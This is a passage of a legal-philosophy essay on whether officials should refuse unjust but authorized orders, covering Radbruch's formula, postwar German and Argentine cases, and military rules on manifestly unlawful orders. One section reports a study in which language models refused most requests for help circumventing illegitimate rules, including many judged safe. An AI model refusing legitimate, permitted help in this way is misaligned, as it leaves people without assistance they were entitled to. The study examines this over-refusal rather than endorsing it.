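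In *Lawful, but Not Really*, Flanagan and de Almeida (2024) tried to address this worry by naming the imaginary country, Figuria, in the answer options. They also asked about conduct instead of statutes. Some of their 390 participants read that Figuria had legalized sexual violence by a man against his wife, and others read that it had never banned it. A comparison group read about something harmless, such as driving on a license more than a year old. Participants called the harmless conduct simply lawful in about 84 percent of cases and the wicked conduct in about 55 percent. They chose "lawful in a sense, but ultimately not lawful at all" for about 10 percent of the harmless cases and 36 percent of the wicked ones.

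People's answers did not clearly differ depending on whether the legislature had lifted a ban or never imposed one. If they meant only that an evil statute is not law, they should have accepted that conduct no statute had ever banned was lawful. Many seem to think that some things are against the law whatever legislatures do or fail to do, a view that most philosophers treat as a caricature of natural law. But 41 percent of the people who judged wicked conduct gave the positivist answer every time, which was the most common consistent pattern. A keyholder who announces that a decree is not law can therefore expect some colleagues to find the claim natural and others to think it is false.

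A second study, with 299 participants, tested some of Fuller's requirements. One of its statutes set a minimum speed of 40 miles per hour and a maximum of 35 on the same road. This time participants most often said that the defective statutes were law in a sense but ultimately not law at all.

Lawyers' views matter more than students' here, because a keyholder will probably consult a lawyer. *Fuller and the Folk* (Donelson and Hannikainen, 2020) found that experienced lawyers and laypeople alike thought that any law would have to follow Fuller's procedural principles, but were less sure that actual laws do. The study did not cover statutes with grossly unjust content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) reports that, when a rule's wording and purpose conflict, lawyers give more weight to the wording than other people do. Lawyers may therefore also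 be slower to deny that a properly enacted statute is law, but this finding isn't direct evidence of that.

### From classification to conduct

None of these experiments measured disobedience. Someone may answer that a racist marriage law is not truly law and still enforce it. People who disapproved of a statute more strongly were also more likely to deny that it was truly law, so even if the deniers disobeyed more often, their disapproval alone could explain it.

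There is some evidence that beliefs about legality affect moral judgment. PsyPost's *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* describes four experiments in which participants judged the same act more harshly when told it was illegal, even if the person had broken the law by accident. One experiment varied whether the law came from a democratic or a totalitarian government, and legality still had an overall effect. This gives Radbruch a little support. If people regard breaking the law as wrong in itself, someone who decides that a decree isn't law has one less reason to feel guilty about defying it. The finding also suggests that people would find it difficult to call a statute law without giving that fact much moral weight, as Hart wanted. But the participants only judged acts in a questionnaire, which is much easier than refusing a superior's order.

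A proper test would randomly assign officials to learn Radbruch's view or Hart's, then give them an unjust but duly authorized order when refusing would harm their own interests. It would also have to check that the two groups disapproved of the order equally. Until someone does this, Radbruch's causal claim and Hart's claim that the plain protest works better both remain guesses.

### Language models and unjust rules

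Researchers can run a version of this test on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because a model will answer thousands of questions about whether to help someone break a rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) used 1,290 invented requests in which a user describes a rule and asks for practical help to get around it. In the control cases, the rule is fair and properly applied. In other cases, the authority behind the rule has seized power or exceeded its jurisdiction, the rule's content is indefensible, or officials apply it unfairly. In the rest, the rule is sound but the user has a compelling reason for an exception. The authorities range from national governments and armies to landlords and clubs.

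An AI model wrote the cases, and automated checks removed those in which a reasonable person could defend the rule. Two human reviewers then approved 98 percent of a sample of 200. Pattison and colleagues gave the cases to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Another model graded the answers without information about which system had written them. An answer counted as help only if it contained concrete advice the user could follow, so a sympathetic suggestion to consult a lawyer counted as a refusal.

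The models refused 75.4 percent of the time when the user had good reason to break the rule. They helped in 24.6 percent of these cases, compared with 4.2 percent of the control cases. Some refusals may have been reasonable, because the advice could have been dangerous for other reasons, but the models refused 59.6 percent of the requests that an automated check classed as safe. Grok 4 helped most often, in 58 percent of the cases with good reason to break the rule, but it also helped users get around fair rules a third of the time. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped in about 8 to 11 percent of the cases with good reason.

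The models helped about six times as often when there was good reason to break the rule, so the rule's existence was not decisive. But it usually outweighed everything else. The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5 percent of these cases. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognize that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. Their figures imply that the models helped only slightly more often when they discussed the problem with the rule (about 26 percent of cases) than when they did not (about 23 percent).

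The 57.5 percent is probably too high, because the grading model identified such discussion more often than human reviewers did. A model could also discuss the question and conclude that the rule was fine. And because a model can't check whether the user's story is true, it has a reason for caution that the experiment doesn't remove. A keyholder who hears that a decree is illegitimate may have the same difficulty.

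None of this is evidence about officials, because a model has no career or pension to lose and its developers have trained it to turn down requests that look harmful. Pattison and colleagues also tested whether models would help a user break a rule, not whether they would carry out an unjust order themselves. The models helped most often, about 33 percent of the time, when the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, the category closest to a seizure of power. But the study's checks had removed every case in which a reasonable person might defend the rule, so they would also have removed a case based on Hungary's law on the retirement of judges.

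## How have courts applied the formula to people who obeyed?

No one has shown that believing in Radbruch's formula makes an official more likely to refuse an order. But courts have used the formula, and arguments much like it, to judge officials who obeyed and the decrees they followed. The main judgments date from 1947 to 2007, and most rely on Radbruch less than one might expect.

### Judges as defendants

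In 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried a group of German judges, prosecutors and justice ministry officials in the Justice Case. The defendants included Schlegelberger, the acting minister who had handed Luftglass to the Gestapo, and Oswald Rothaug, who had presided over a special court in Nuremberg.

Jabłoński (2026), in *Lex iniusta non est lex*, reconstructs Rothaug's best-known case. In March 1942 his court sentenced Leo Katzenberger, a Jewish businessman, to death over an alleged affair with a German woman, Irene Seiler. The court had no proof of an affair, and the racial statute that banned one did not carry the death penalty. So Rothaug rejected the first indictment and made the prosecutor draft another, adding a wartime decree that allowed a death sentence. The decree covered people who exploited wartime conditions, and Katzenberger had visited Seiler in the evening,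 during the blackout. Another judge, Ferber, later testified that this had bent the law considerably.

The tribunal acted under Control Council Law No. 10, the Allied law on crimes against humanity. It found that Rothaug's court had condemned Katzenberger only because he was a Jew, and it sentenced Rothaug to life imprisonment. Schlegelberger argued that if he had resigned, a worse man would have taken his place. His successor did turn out to be worse, but the tribunal still sentenced Schlegelberger to life imprisonment.

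The judgment imposed on lawyers a duty to refuse to take part in manifest injustice, which is why Jabłoński thinks it put Radbruch's formula into practice. But the tribunal didn't need the formula to impose that duty. Because the Allied law overrode German statutes, the judges could accept that the decrees Rothaug applied had been law and still convict him for how he used them, which is closer to Hart's position than to Radbruch's.

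The standard did not last. Jabłoński explains that West German courts later required proof that a Nazi judge had known he was perverting the law, so a judge who sincerely believed in the regime had a defense. Radbruch had described much the same rule in 1946. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, conceded that West German courts had failed to hold Nazi judges to account, but by then few of those judges were still alive.

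### The decree that took citizenship from Jewish emigrants

On November 25, 1941, an ordinance stripped Jews living abroad of their German nationality, and the state took their property. In 1968, the German Constitutional Court had to decide whether the ordinance had ever been law. The dispute concerned the estate of a Jewish lawyer who had fled to Amsterdam before the Germans deported him in 1942. German inheritance law applied only if he had still been German. The court held that the ordinance was void from the beginning. Seidel cites the case as an example of the disavowal clause, because the ordinance deliberately denied equality.

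Calling the ordinance void created a difficulty, because if it had never been law, every emigrant was still a German, including those who wanted nothing more to do with Germany. The postwar constitution restores citizenship to people who apply for it or return to live in the country. The court read this as protecting everyone else from having German nationality forced on them. So even in the clearest of cases, the judges could not simply act as though the ordinance had never existed.

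English judges considered the same ordinance in a tax case, *Oppenheimer v Cattermole* (1975). Meier Oppenheimer had left Germany for England in 1939 and become British in 1948. Under a treaty between the two countries, he owed no British tax on his German pension if he was German as well as British. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, ruled against him. It held that German law did not count him as a German in the years at issue, because he had taken another nationality and never applied to regain German nationality.

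Lord Cross also thought the ordinance was "so grave an infringement of human rights" that English judges ought to refuse to recognize it as law at all. Lord Pearson disagreed, because he thought a government that Britain had recognized, however wicked, had the power to decide who its nationals were. Lord Cross's remark did not determine the result, so it was weak precedent, but later English judges have built on it.

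### Shootings at the Berlin Wall

After Germany reunited in 1990, its courts again had to decide whether to punish people, this time for the killings at the East German border. The earlier Constitutional Court and House of Lords cases had not raised that question. About two and a half million people had left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961. To stop more people from leaving, the East German government built the Berlin Wall and laid mines along the border. West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths, and a private group counted 938.

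On paper, the rules put substantial limits on when guards could shoot. The European Court of Human Rights' *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) reproduces section 27 of the State Borders Act of 1982, which allowed guards to use guns only as a last resort, to prevent what looked like a serious crime or to arrest someone strongly suspected of one. They normally had to give a warning first, and they had to spare life where possible and give first aid to anyone they wounded. Leaving the country without permission was ordinarily a lesser offense, but became a serious one if, for example, people did it together or by dangerous means.

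The government ordered guards to protect the border at all costs and to arrest "border violators" or "annihilate" them. If someone got across, the guards on duty could expect the military prosecutor to investigate them. On December 1, 1984, two guards shot Michael-Horst Schmidt, who was 20, in the back as he climbed the Wall on a ladder. Nobody gave him first aid, and he had bled to death by the time he reached a hospital two hours later. The guards received congratulations, and the only regret anyone expressed was about how much ammunition they had used.

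In November 1992 the Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions of these two guards, who had relied on section 27. According to Seidel, the court used Radbruch's own words, holding that the section contradicted justice so intolerably that it had to yield as "flawed law." The court stressed that it was not equating East Germany with the Nazi state. Because the formula was imprecise, the court supplemented it with human rights treaties, chiefly the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which East Germany had ratified in 1974 but never made part of its domestic law.

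The court also had an argument that did not rely on Radbruch, which it used in 1994 against Heinz Kessler, a former defense minister, and his deputy, Fritz Streletz. It held that section 27, read correctly in light of its own limits, the East German constitution and the country's treaties, did not justify such killings even at the time. The two arguments are inconsistent, because if section 27 never allowed the shootings, there was no unjust statute for the formula to remove. Lawyers often plead inconsistent arguments in the alternative, but only one of these can describe East German law correctly.

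The Constitutional Court upheld the convictions in 1996. It found extreme injustice in the orders that the East German leadership had added to the firearms rules, because those orders left no room for proportionality. It did not condemn the wording of the rules, which corresponded to West Germany's own. The court cited Radbruch at length, but only to remove the defense. It didn't need a higher law to find a crime, because the East German criminal code already punished intentional killing severely. The courts then sentenced the defendants under West German law, which was milder.

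### What the European Court relied on

Kessler, Streletz and Egon Krenz, East Germany's last Communist leader, took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights. RFE/RL reported that Krenz called himself a victim of "winner's justice" because the shootings had been legal in East Germany. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting people of something that was not a crime under national or international law when they did it. On March 22, 2001, the court unanimously ruled against all three.

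The court did not apply Radbruch's formula. It declined to choose between the German courts' arguments and looked mainly at what East German law had required. The constitution called every citizen's liberty inviolable. The firearms rules required guards to preserve life. Article 95 of the criminal code barred anyone who had violated human rights from citing a statute or an order as a defense. The leaders had added secret orders on top of the statutes published in the official gazette, and the resulting practice left the legislation behind it "emptied of its substance". The court held that such a practice was not "law" under Article 7. Seidel mentions the legal scholar Seow Hon Tan's suggestion that the court avoided Radbruch so as not to seem to equate East German crimes with Hitler's.

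This reasoning owes more to Fuller than to Radbruch. Secret orders violate Fuller's requirement of publicity, and officials who ignore the published rules violate his requirement of congruence. A government that avoided both failures might therefore have escaped this reasoning. Judge Boštjan Zupančič, who voted with the rest, pointed out that if East Germany had written the guards' impunity into a statute, "this would have been a different case." That case would probably have depended on a separate clause of the Convention, which allows punishment for acts that are criminal under principles common to civilized nations. Germany had joined the Convention with a reservation limiting its use of that clause. The judgment therefore leaves the legalized order, the hardest case for a keyholder, largely undecided.

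The court held that the statute never permitted the shots because none of the victims had committed a serious border offense. That reasoning looks doubtful even on the court's own terms, since the 1979 code listed crossing "jointly with others" as serious, and two of the victims, Lutz Schmidt and Chris Gueffroy, had each tried to cross with a companion. The duty to preserve life may still have made those shots unlawful, but the text supported the victims less clearly than the court suggested. Judge Egils Levits was franker, writing that East German courts would never have reached this result and that the rights in the constitution were there for propaganda. He still thought a democratic court should apply those rights as written.

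### The objection from retroactive punishment

The defendants said the courts had violated Germany's constitution, which forbids punishing an act unless a statute made it punishable beforehand. No East German prosecutor had charged them, no East German court had read the firearms rules narrowly, and the state gave medals to guards who killed. A court that later announces what those rules meant, or that they were too unjust to be valid, gives people notice of the law only after they have acted.

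Murder was always a crime in East Germany, but that alone doesn't justify the convictions, because a defense is part of the law too. If the police may shoot an armed robber today, a court can't convict an officer next year on the ground that the permission has since lapsed. The Constitutional Court accepted that the ban on retroactive punishment normally protects defenses as well as definitions of crimes. It then argued that the ban is absolute because citizens can trust statutes made by a democratic legislature bound to respect basic rights. A state that outlaws killing, and then excuses and even encourages killings that gravely violate human rights, gives nobody a basis for such trust. The defendants therefore lost this one defense but kept every other protection of East German law.

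Hart would probably have preferred this to the claim that East German law had never allowed the shootings. He wanted a new government to admit when it sacrificed a valuable principle, and the court came close to doing so by calling the ban absolute and then restricting it. The legislature was more open still, passing a statute in 1993 under which the years from 1949 to 1990 did not count toward the time limits for such prosecutions.

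However, the argument has the uncomfortable consequence that it gives the least protection to people under the worst governments, who also have the least say in what their statutes contain. That matters little for Krenz or Kessler, who had helped to create the practice they cited in their defense. As Zupančič observed, accepting that defense would have let them legislate in their own case. It matters more for an ordinary soldier, who had no part in creating the practice.

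### The private and his commanders

The European Court of Human Rights decided such a soldier's case, *K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001), on the same day. K.-H. W. had signed up for three years because his father, a career officer, wanted him to. One night in February 1972, when he was 20, he and another guard saw Manfred Weylandt, aged 29, swimming away from East Berlin. They shouted, fired warning shots, then fired at him. A bullet hit Weylandt in the head, and he drowned. Each guard received a decoration and a 150-mark bonus. Officials told Weylandt's widow that he had killed himself and that they had already buried his ashes.

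| Defendant | Position | Deaths in the case | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | Defense minister, 1985–1989 | 7 | 7 years 6 months |
| Krenz | Member of the Politburo and the National Defense Council from 1983 | 4 | 6 years 6 months |
| Streletz | Deputy defense minister, 1979–1989 | 6 | 5 years 6 months |
| K.-H. W. | Border guard, aged 20 | 1 | 1 year 10 months, suspended |

German courts convicted the leaders as indirect perpetrators, applying the theory Radbruch had favored for informers who used a court to kill. They treated the guard more leniently but still convicted him of homicide. East German law excused soldiers who followed orders unless the order manifestly broke the law. The Federal Court of Justice held that firing bursts at an unarmed swimmer was so dreadful that even an indoctrinated man must have seen at once that it was wrong. The trial court also said that the guard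 could safely have aimed into the water, since nobody could have traced the bullets below the surface. A keyholder would rarely have this option, because a system that checks signatures shows who has not signed.

The Constitutional Court let the guard's conviction stand but had misgivings about it. The leadership had stretched the justification to cover what guards did, so it was "not self-evident" that an average soldier could tell what was unlawful. In the court's view, a serious violation of human rights did not by itself show that the crime was obvious to the guard. It said the lower courts should have looked more closely at his education and indoctrination.

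The European Court of Human Rights upheld his conviction by 14 votes to 3. The majority reasoned that anyone could read the constitution and the criminal code, that he had enlisted knowing he might have to shoot at unarmed people, and that even a private may not give "total, blind obedience" to orders that flagrantly violate human rights. The treaty argument was weak because Weylandt died more than two years before East Germany ratified the covenant. Three of the seven deaths in Kessler's case also came before ratification. The court therefore relied on East German law and the general standing of the right to life.

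Judge Ireneu Cabral Barreto dissented. He thought the test should be what a normal person in the same time and place could have foreseen. There were no precedents to consult, and it was easy to guess what an East German lawyer would have advised. The guard could, however, foresee an inquiry if he let the swimmer escape. Cabral Barreto added that the 15-year time limit for prosecuting homicide had run out in 1987, and that the guard was more a victim of the regime than one of its agents.

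Judge Matti Pellonpää also dissented, and Zupančič joined him, though both had voted against the leaders. The constitution gave responsibility for defense to the bodies that issued the orders. It also made one of those bodies, the Council of State, rather than a court, responsible for resolving doubts about whether rules were constitutional. Pellonpää thought it unreasonable to expect a private to resolve a conflict between such orders and the firearms statute by the methods of a free country. He noted that in 1988 a West German court had acquitted a customs officer who had fired at a fleeing motorcyclist. Pellonpää wrote that the guard would have deserved all admiration if he had refused, but that his failure to refuse was not a foreseeable crime.

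Judge Nicolas Bratza voted with the majority "with some hesitation," and Judge Nina Vajić joined his opinion. Bratza accepted that the guard could hardly have expected to be prosecuted. But the question was whether the guard could have known that he was committing an offense, and on that Bratza deferred to the German courts. The distinction is sound, because a man can know that he is breaking the law and also know that nobody will charge him. However, much of the evidence that the guard knew his act was a crime shows only that he must have known it was a terrible thing to do.

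The division among the judges counts against Alexy's claim that the more extreme an injustice is, the more surely people recognize it. Five of the 17 judges denied or seriously doubted that a soldier in 1972 could tell that shooting an unarmed man in the water was a crime.

### Argentina's amnesties

The Argentine cases concern statutes that protected people after they had obeyed. The military dictatorship, which had made thousands of people disappear, ended in 1983. Congress then passed two laws that together blocked most prosecutions. The Full Stop Law of 1986 set a short deadline for new charges, and the Due Obedience Law of 1987 presumed that lower-ranking men had acted under orders they could not question.

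In *Simón* (2005), which concerned a former policeman accused over the disappearance of a couple and the taking of their baby, the Supreme Court struck down both laws. In *Mazzeo* (2007), it refused to let a presidential pardon protect a general. As Seidel explains, the court relied mainly on *ius cogens*, the rules of international law that no state may set aside, and held that neither statutes nor pardons could shield crimes against humanity from punishment. One judge, Eugenio Zaffaroni, explicitly cited Radbruch's formula.

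Seidel argues that the German and Argentine courts applied the same test under different names. Each measured a statute against a higher standard and refused to recognize the statute once its injustice passed a threshold. He concludes that the formula is theoretically inconsistent, but that courts have used it with restraint and that it has helped them condemn extreme injustice without abandoning legal certainty.

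Courts have applied the formula with restraint. The Constitutional Court has repeatedly said that a merely unjust statute can still be valid, because it too creates some order. The cases also suggest that courts can manage without the formula. The Nuremberg tribunal relied on an Allied law, the European Court of Human Rights on East Germany's own statutes, and Argentina on *ius cogens*. Seidel himself notes that Portugal and Colombia dealt with their pasts without judgments based on Radbruch. These countries all had a new political order that was willing to re-examine what had happened under the old one, and where that willingness exists, judges seem to find an argument.

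### After the fact, or from abroad

In nearly all these cases, a court judged past acts after the regime had fallen, or judged a foreign decree from outside the country. Argentina fits this pattern less well than it seems, because its Supreme Court overrode amnesties that an elected Congress had passed, partly to calm a rebellious army. The court did so to allow the punishment of an earlier regime's crimes.

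A better exception comes from England. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq issued a decree that transferred Kuwait Airways' planes to its own state airline. In 2002 the House of Lords, drawing on the *Oppenheimer* case, refused to recognize the decree because it flagrantly violated international law, and held the Iraqi airline liable. The airline had acted under its own government's decree, and that government, led by Saddam Hussein, was still in power at the time of the ruling.

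Another exception occurred outside the courts. A 1969 agreement obliged Hungary to stop East Germans from leaving through its territory for third countries. According to the European Court of Human Rights, Hungary suspended this obligation in September 1989 and opened its border with Austria, citing the covenant's articles on the right to life and the right to leave one's country. The Wall fell two months later. Hungary controlled an exit and refused to keep it closed, on stated legal grounds, while the East German regime was still in power. This would be an encouraging precedent for a scheme in which some keyholders are foreign states, but Hungary was a sovereign country relying on a treaty, and East Germany could not dismiss or arrest its government.

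Inside the country, the judgments serve mainly as a warning, and a faint one for people in junior positions. K.-H. W. would have risked an investigation the next morning if he had let Weylandt swim away. He received a bonus for shooting, and he was convicted 21 years later, with a suspended sentence, only because his state had collapsed. The warning is stronger for people at the top, who went to prison, and for anyone who has heard the objections. The court counted international criticism of the border regime against the East German leaders, so a keyholder who signs after a United Nations committee has condemned a decree will find it harder to plead ignorance.

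The German method also works only if an ordinary crime remains after the formula removes the defense. In the border cases, that crime was homicide. Signing a license for a set of chips is not a crime in itself, so if a later court strikes down the decree that ordered it, there may be nothing to convict the signer of, unless the computation led to killings or unlawful arrests that the signer could foresee. Radbruch's examples of lawlessness included the enactments that gave one party the whole state, but none of these defendants went to prison for helping a party take power.

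None of these judgments protected a person who had refused. A company with assets in several countries might benefit from *Oppenheimer* and the Iraqi airline case, because a foreign court could decline to enforce a penalty for disobeying a sufficiently monstrous decree. But an engineer living in the country that issued the decree would still face its courts.

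## What standards for refusing orders do soldiers and civil servants already have?

The courts that used Radbruch's formula could take years over a case, and most were backed by a new government. A soldier may have only a minute to decide whether to obey an order, with the officer who gave it standing there. Armies and civil services have written rules for people in this position. The best known is the manifest illegality standard, under which a subordinate must refuse an order that is obviously unlawful.

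### The black flag

On October 29, 1956, shortly before its campaign in Sinai, Israel declared a curfew on Arab villages, and troops at Kafr Qasim had orders to shoot people who broke it. About half an hour after the announcement, villagers who had not heard it came home from their fields. The troops killed 49 people, including women and children, by Al-Monitor's count (2016). The trial in 1957 and 1958 established the doctrine of the manifestly unlawful order in Israeli military law, according to *Black flag at a crossroads*.

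Benjamin Halevy, the lead judge, wrote that manifest illegality "must wave like a black flag over the given order." A merely formal or obscure illegality was not enough. Ynetnews' *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'* quotes the verdict as requiring an illegality that "pierces the eye and revolts the heart." Halevy added that this assumes the eye is not blind and the heart is not corrupt.

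Under this test, soldiers must obey an order that is only technically unlawful, and a court will not punish them for obeying it. But they must refuse an order that has the black flag over it, and they cannot plead the order as a defense if they obey. Soldiers can apply the test without looking up the law. The test doesn't excuse a man who hates the villagers and feels no revulsion, because the court asks how a decent person would have reacted. The court sent eight men to prison, three of them for 15 years or more, though all eight were free by early 1960.

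Even lawyers do not always agree on which orders are manifestly unlawful. Just Security describes an argument by Eli Bachar, a former chief legal adviser to Israel's domestic security service, that an order for an airstrike was manifestly unlawful. He reasoned that the commanders did not deny knowing the strike would kill about ten civilians, whereas in earlier cases they had denied such knowledge. If he was right, whether the order was manifestly unlawful depended on what the commanders expected, which a pilot might not have known.

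### Who pays for a mistake?

The U.S. Manual for Courts-Martial, reproduced in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), says that an order to perform a military duty "may be inferred to be lawful" and that a subordinate disobeys it at his peril. The inference does not cover "a patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime." The manual also says that conscience, religion and personal philosophy cannot excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order. An American soldier who follows Hart and refuses an order while accepting that it is law has therefore more or less admitted the offense.

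A military judge later decides whether the order was lawful. A service member who refused it because he honestly but mistakenly believed it was unlawful ordinarily has no defense. One who obeyed an unlawful order has a defense unless he knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

Suppose a soldier thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an order is unlawful, and reasonable people could disagree. If he refuses and the army prosecutes him, he has a 40 percent chance of conviction by his own estimate. If he obeys, he is safe either way, because he did not know that the order was unlawful and could not reasonably have been expected to know. A soldier who cares only about avoiding prison will therefore obey every order that is not obviously criminal. This is more or less the intended result. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual tells subordinates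 that they need not screen orders for questionable points of legality, though they must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on the shipwrecked.

An American service member who willfully disobeys a superior commissioned officer can get five years in prison and a dishonorable discharge, or the death penalty in wartime. The punishment may be much lighter. A court-martial gave Michael New, a soldier who refused to wear United Nations insignia on his uniform, a bad-conduct discharge, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. In Britain the maximum for disobeying a lawful command is ten years in prison.

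William Calley, who took part in the massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, said he had been following orders. The court answered that even "the most ignorant person in the United States Army in Vietnam" would have known that such killings were illegal, according to War on the Rocks. A court-martial sentenced Calley to life, but he served only about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest.

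Maurer (2026) points out in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that American military law does not exactly define an unlawful order or make obeying one a separate offense. A soldier who obeys such an order can be punished only for the crime he was told to commit.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has a similar rule for people who obeyed. Under Article 33, which the ICRC's *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* prints in full, an order from a government or superior excuses a defendant only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defense mainly helps people accused of war crimes.

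Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German foreign ministry, explains in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* that Article 33 was a compromise between states that wanted no such defense and others, led by the United States, that were worried about their own soldiers. Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, reads the article as an excuse and not a justification, so the act remains wrong even when the court acquits the defendant. The reason for such an excuse, according to Ceccaroni (2026) in *Guilty of Obedience*, is that a subordinate who has no means of checking an order cannot fairly be expected to refuse it.

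The International Criminal Court first discussed Article 33, its rule on superior orders, in its judgment on Al Hassan, who had worked for the Islamist group Ansar Dine when it ruled Timbuktu. The defense had barely argued the point, but the judges added that Article 33 protects only people who commit a crime themselves, not people who assist one. Langmack thinks this makes little sense, because a soldier in a distant command center who organizes supplies for a crime may know even less about it than the person who commits it. If the court keeps to this reading, anyone who only supplies the means for a crime, such as computing power, will be unable to plead superior orders there.

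Article 33 also does nothing for people who refuse. They face their own country's courts, under their own country's rules on disobedience.

### What Germany wrote down after the war

When West Germany rearmed in the 1950s, the parliamentary committee working on its Soldiers' Act was convinced that there could be no blind obedience in a modern force, according to a Bundestag report. Section 11 of the act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz über die Rechtsstellung der Soldaten*, 1956) requires soldiers to carry out orders completely, conscientiously and at once. But they may ignore an order that violates human dignity or has no official purpose, and they must not follow an order if doing so would be a crime. Soldiers who follow such a criminal order anyway are guilty only if they realize that it is a crime or if this is obvious from the circumstances they know.

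Teaching slides from the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, give humiliation as an example of a violation of dignity and cleaning the boss's private car as an example of an order with no official purpose. Other unlawful orders can still be binding. Members of the Bundestag questioning a deployment abroad said this creates a dilemma, because soldiers must at first obey a properly issued order even if its content breaks the law, but must not obey if they would commit a crime by doing so.

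German law is more lenient than American law toward a soldier who refuses an order by mistake. A German soldier who wrongly believes that an order violates dignity escapes responsibility if he could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have been expected to file a complaint instead. Otherwise he risks up to three years in prison. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, accordingly describe the German right to refuse as wide and the American one as narrow. Austria's military criminal code also exempts soldiers from punishment for disobeying an order that violates dignity (JUSLINE, *§ 17 MilStG Straflosigkeit der Nichtbefolgung von Befehlen*).

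German civil servants follow a slower procedure under section 63 of the Federal Civil Servants Act. An official who doubts that an instruction is lawful must promptly tell the immediate superior. If the superior confirms the instruction and the doubts remain, the official must raise them with the next superior up. If that person also confirms it, the official must comply but is no longer responsible for the result, and can ask for the confirmation in writing. This protection does not cover conduct that violates human dignity or that the official can recognize as an offense.

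The procedure gives a worried official an alternative to obeying or rebelling, and it leaves a document with a superior's name on it. But it usually ends in compliance, because a ministry determined to go ahead only has to confirm the instruction twice.

| Who receives the order | When to refuse | Maximum penalty for a wrong refusal | Consequence of wrongly obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| American soldier | The order is patently illegal | Five years for defying a commissioned officer in peacetime, death in war | Trial for the underlying crime if the illegality was known or obvious |
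| German soldier | May refuse if it violates dignity or has no official purpose, must refuse if it requires a crime | Three years, with an excuse for some mistakes | Trial for the crime if the soldier knew or it was obvious |
| German civil servant | After two confirmations, only if it violates dignity or is a recognizable offense | Dismissal | Personal responsibility, despite the confirmations |

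Article 20(4) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, also gives all Germans the right to resist anyone, including a government, who sets out to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is possible. Parliament added the article in 1968. The Constitutional Court had already said in 1956 that the wrong must be obvious, and that legal remedies must offer so little hope that resistance is the last means left.

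Unlike the others, this rule is directly about a seizure of power, but its condition makes it hard to use early. People must go to court for as long as the courts still work, and after that nobody with authority is left to confirm that the right to resist applies. A judge who loses his post under a retirement law like Hungary's can sue, so he probably has no right to resist it, although resistance may be most effective then.

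### When the statute is the problem

Under most of these rules, an order is measured against existing law, whereas under Radbruch's formula the law itself is measured against justice. A patently illegal order is typically one that directs a crime, and a legislature can often remove the illegality by legalizing the act. Manifest illegality is therefore a good ground for refusing a brutal officer's criminal order, but a poor one when the law permits the act.

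Even people who would refuse an illegal order may obey it once a statute authorizes it. Maurer cites a survey of more than 700 American paratroopers from the late 1970s. Those most committed to the military were the most likely to endorse obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, but not definitely illegal ones. These are only survey answers, but they suggest that loyal officers are a good safeguard against illegal orders and a weak one if a statute makes those orders legal.

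People have tried to extend the black flag test to statutes. The 2016 Ynetnews opinion piece argued that officials must refuse to carry out a bill legalizing Israeli outposts in the West Bank if it became law. But Halevy was describing obvious violations of the law, and the bill's supporters could reply that parliament was changing the law, not violating it. Parliament passed the bill in 2017, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2020.

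A dignity clause closes more of the gap because it makes a moral standard part of the law. The Basic Law declares human dignity inviolable and forbids parliament to remove that principle by amendment. It also binds the administration to *Gesetz und Recht*, as a Bundestag research paper notes. This means roughly "statute and law," which leaves room for law that is not in any statute. Hart accepted that a legal system can adopt moral standards by enactment, so he and Radbruch could agree that an order violating dignity is unlawful in Germany. If Lothar Kreyssig were a guardian judge there today and parliament legalized the killing of his wards, he could still say that the statute was invalid under the written constitution.

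A 2005 German statute allowed the defense minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The Constitutional Court struck down this power in 2006, partly because it violated innocent passengers' dignity by treating them as mere objects. For about a year, a fighter pilot could have received such an order under this statute, and the dignity clause in the Soldiers' Act would have given him a ground for refusing. Refusing would have been a considerable risk, since many lawyers thought the statute was valid.

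International law works similarly, because a national parliament cannot repeal it for other countries. Under Article 33, an order to commit genocide is manifestly unlawful even if national statutes permit it. But the International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, not for seizing power. Dignity has much the same limitation. Torture plainly violates it, but a statute that postpones an election or gives one man sole command of the army need not humiliate anybody. The rules that override statutes are strongest against atrocities, and the only one Germany has against a concentration of power is the right of resistance, which has a demanding condition.

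A written standard also depends on the courts that apply it. Under East Germany's criminal code, refusing an order was no crime if carrying it out would violate international law or a criminal statute. The guards at the Berlin Wall could have read this, but they had good reason to doubt that a court would honor it.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

On November 18, 2025, six members of Congress released a video urging American soldiers and intelligence officers to disobey illegal orders. "You can refuse illegal orders," said Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. President Trump accused them of seditious conspiracy. Kelly was right about the existing rule and, if anything, understated it, since soldiers must refuse a clearly illegal order to commit a war crime. But his statement doesn't help a soldier work out which orders are illegal.

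The military was then attacking boats that the government said were carrying drugs, and most of the experts who commented thought the strikes were unlawful. Maurer doubts that an ordinary drone operator could have known this from the Law of War Manual. The order came down the chain of command, had a military purpose and did not violate the operator's own rights. An order to kill shipwrecked survivors would have been different, because the manual uses that as its example of a clearly illegal order.

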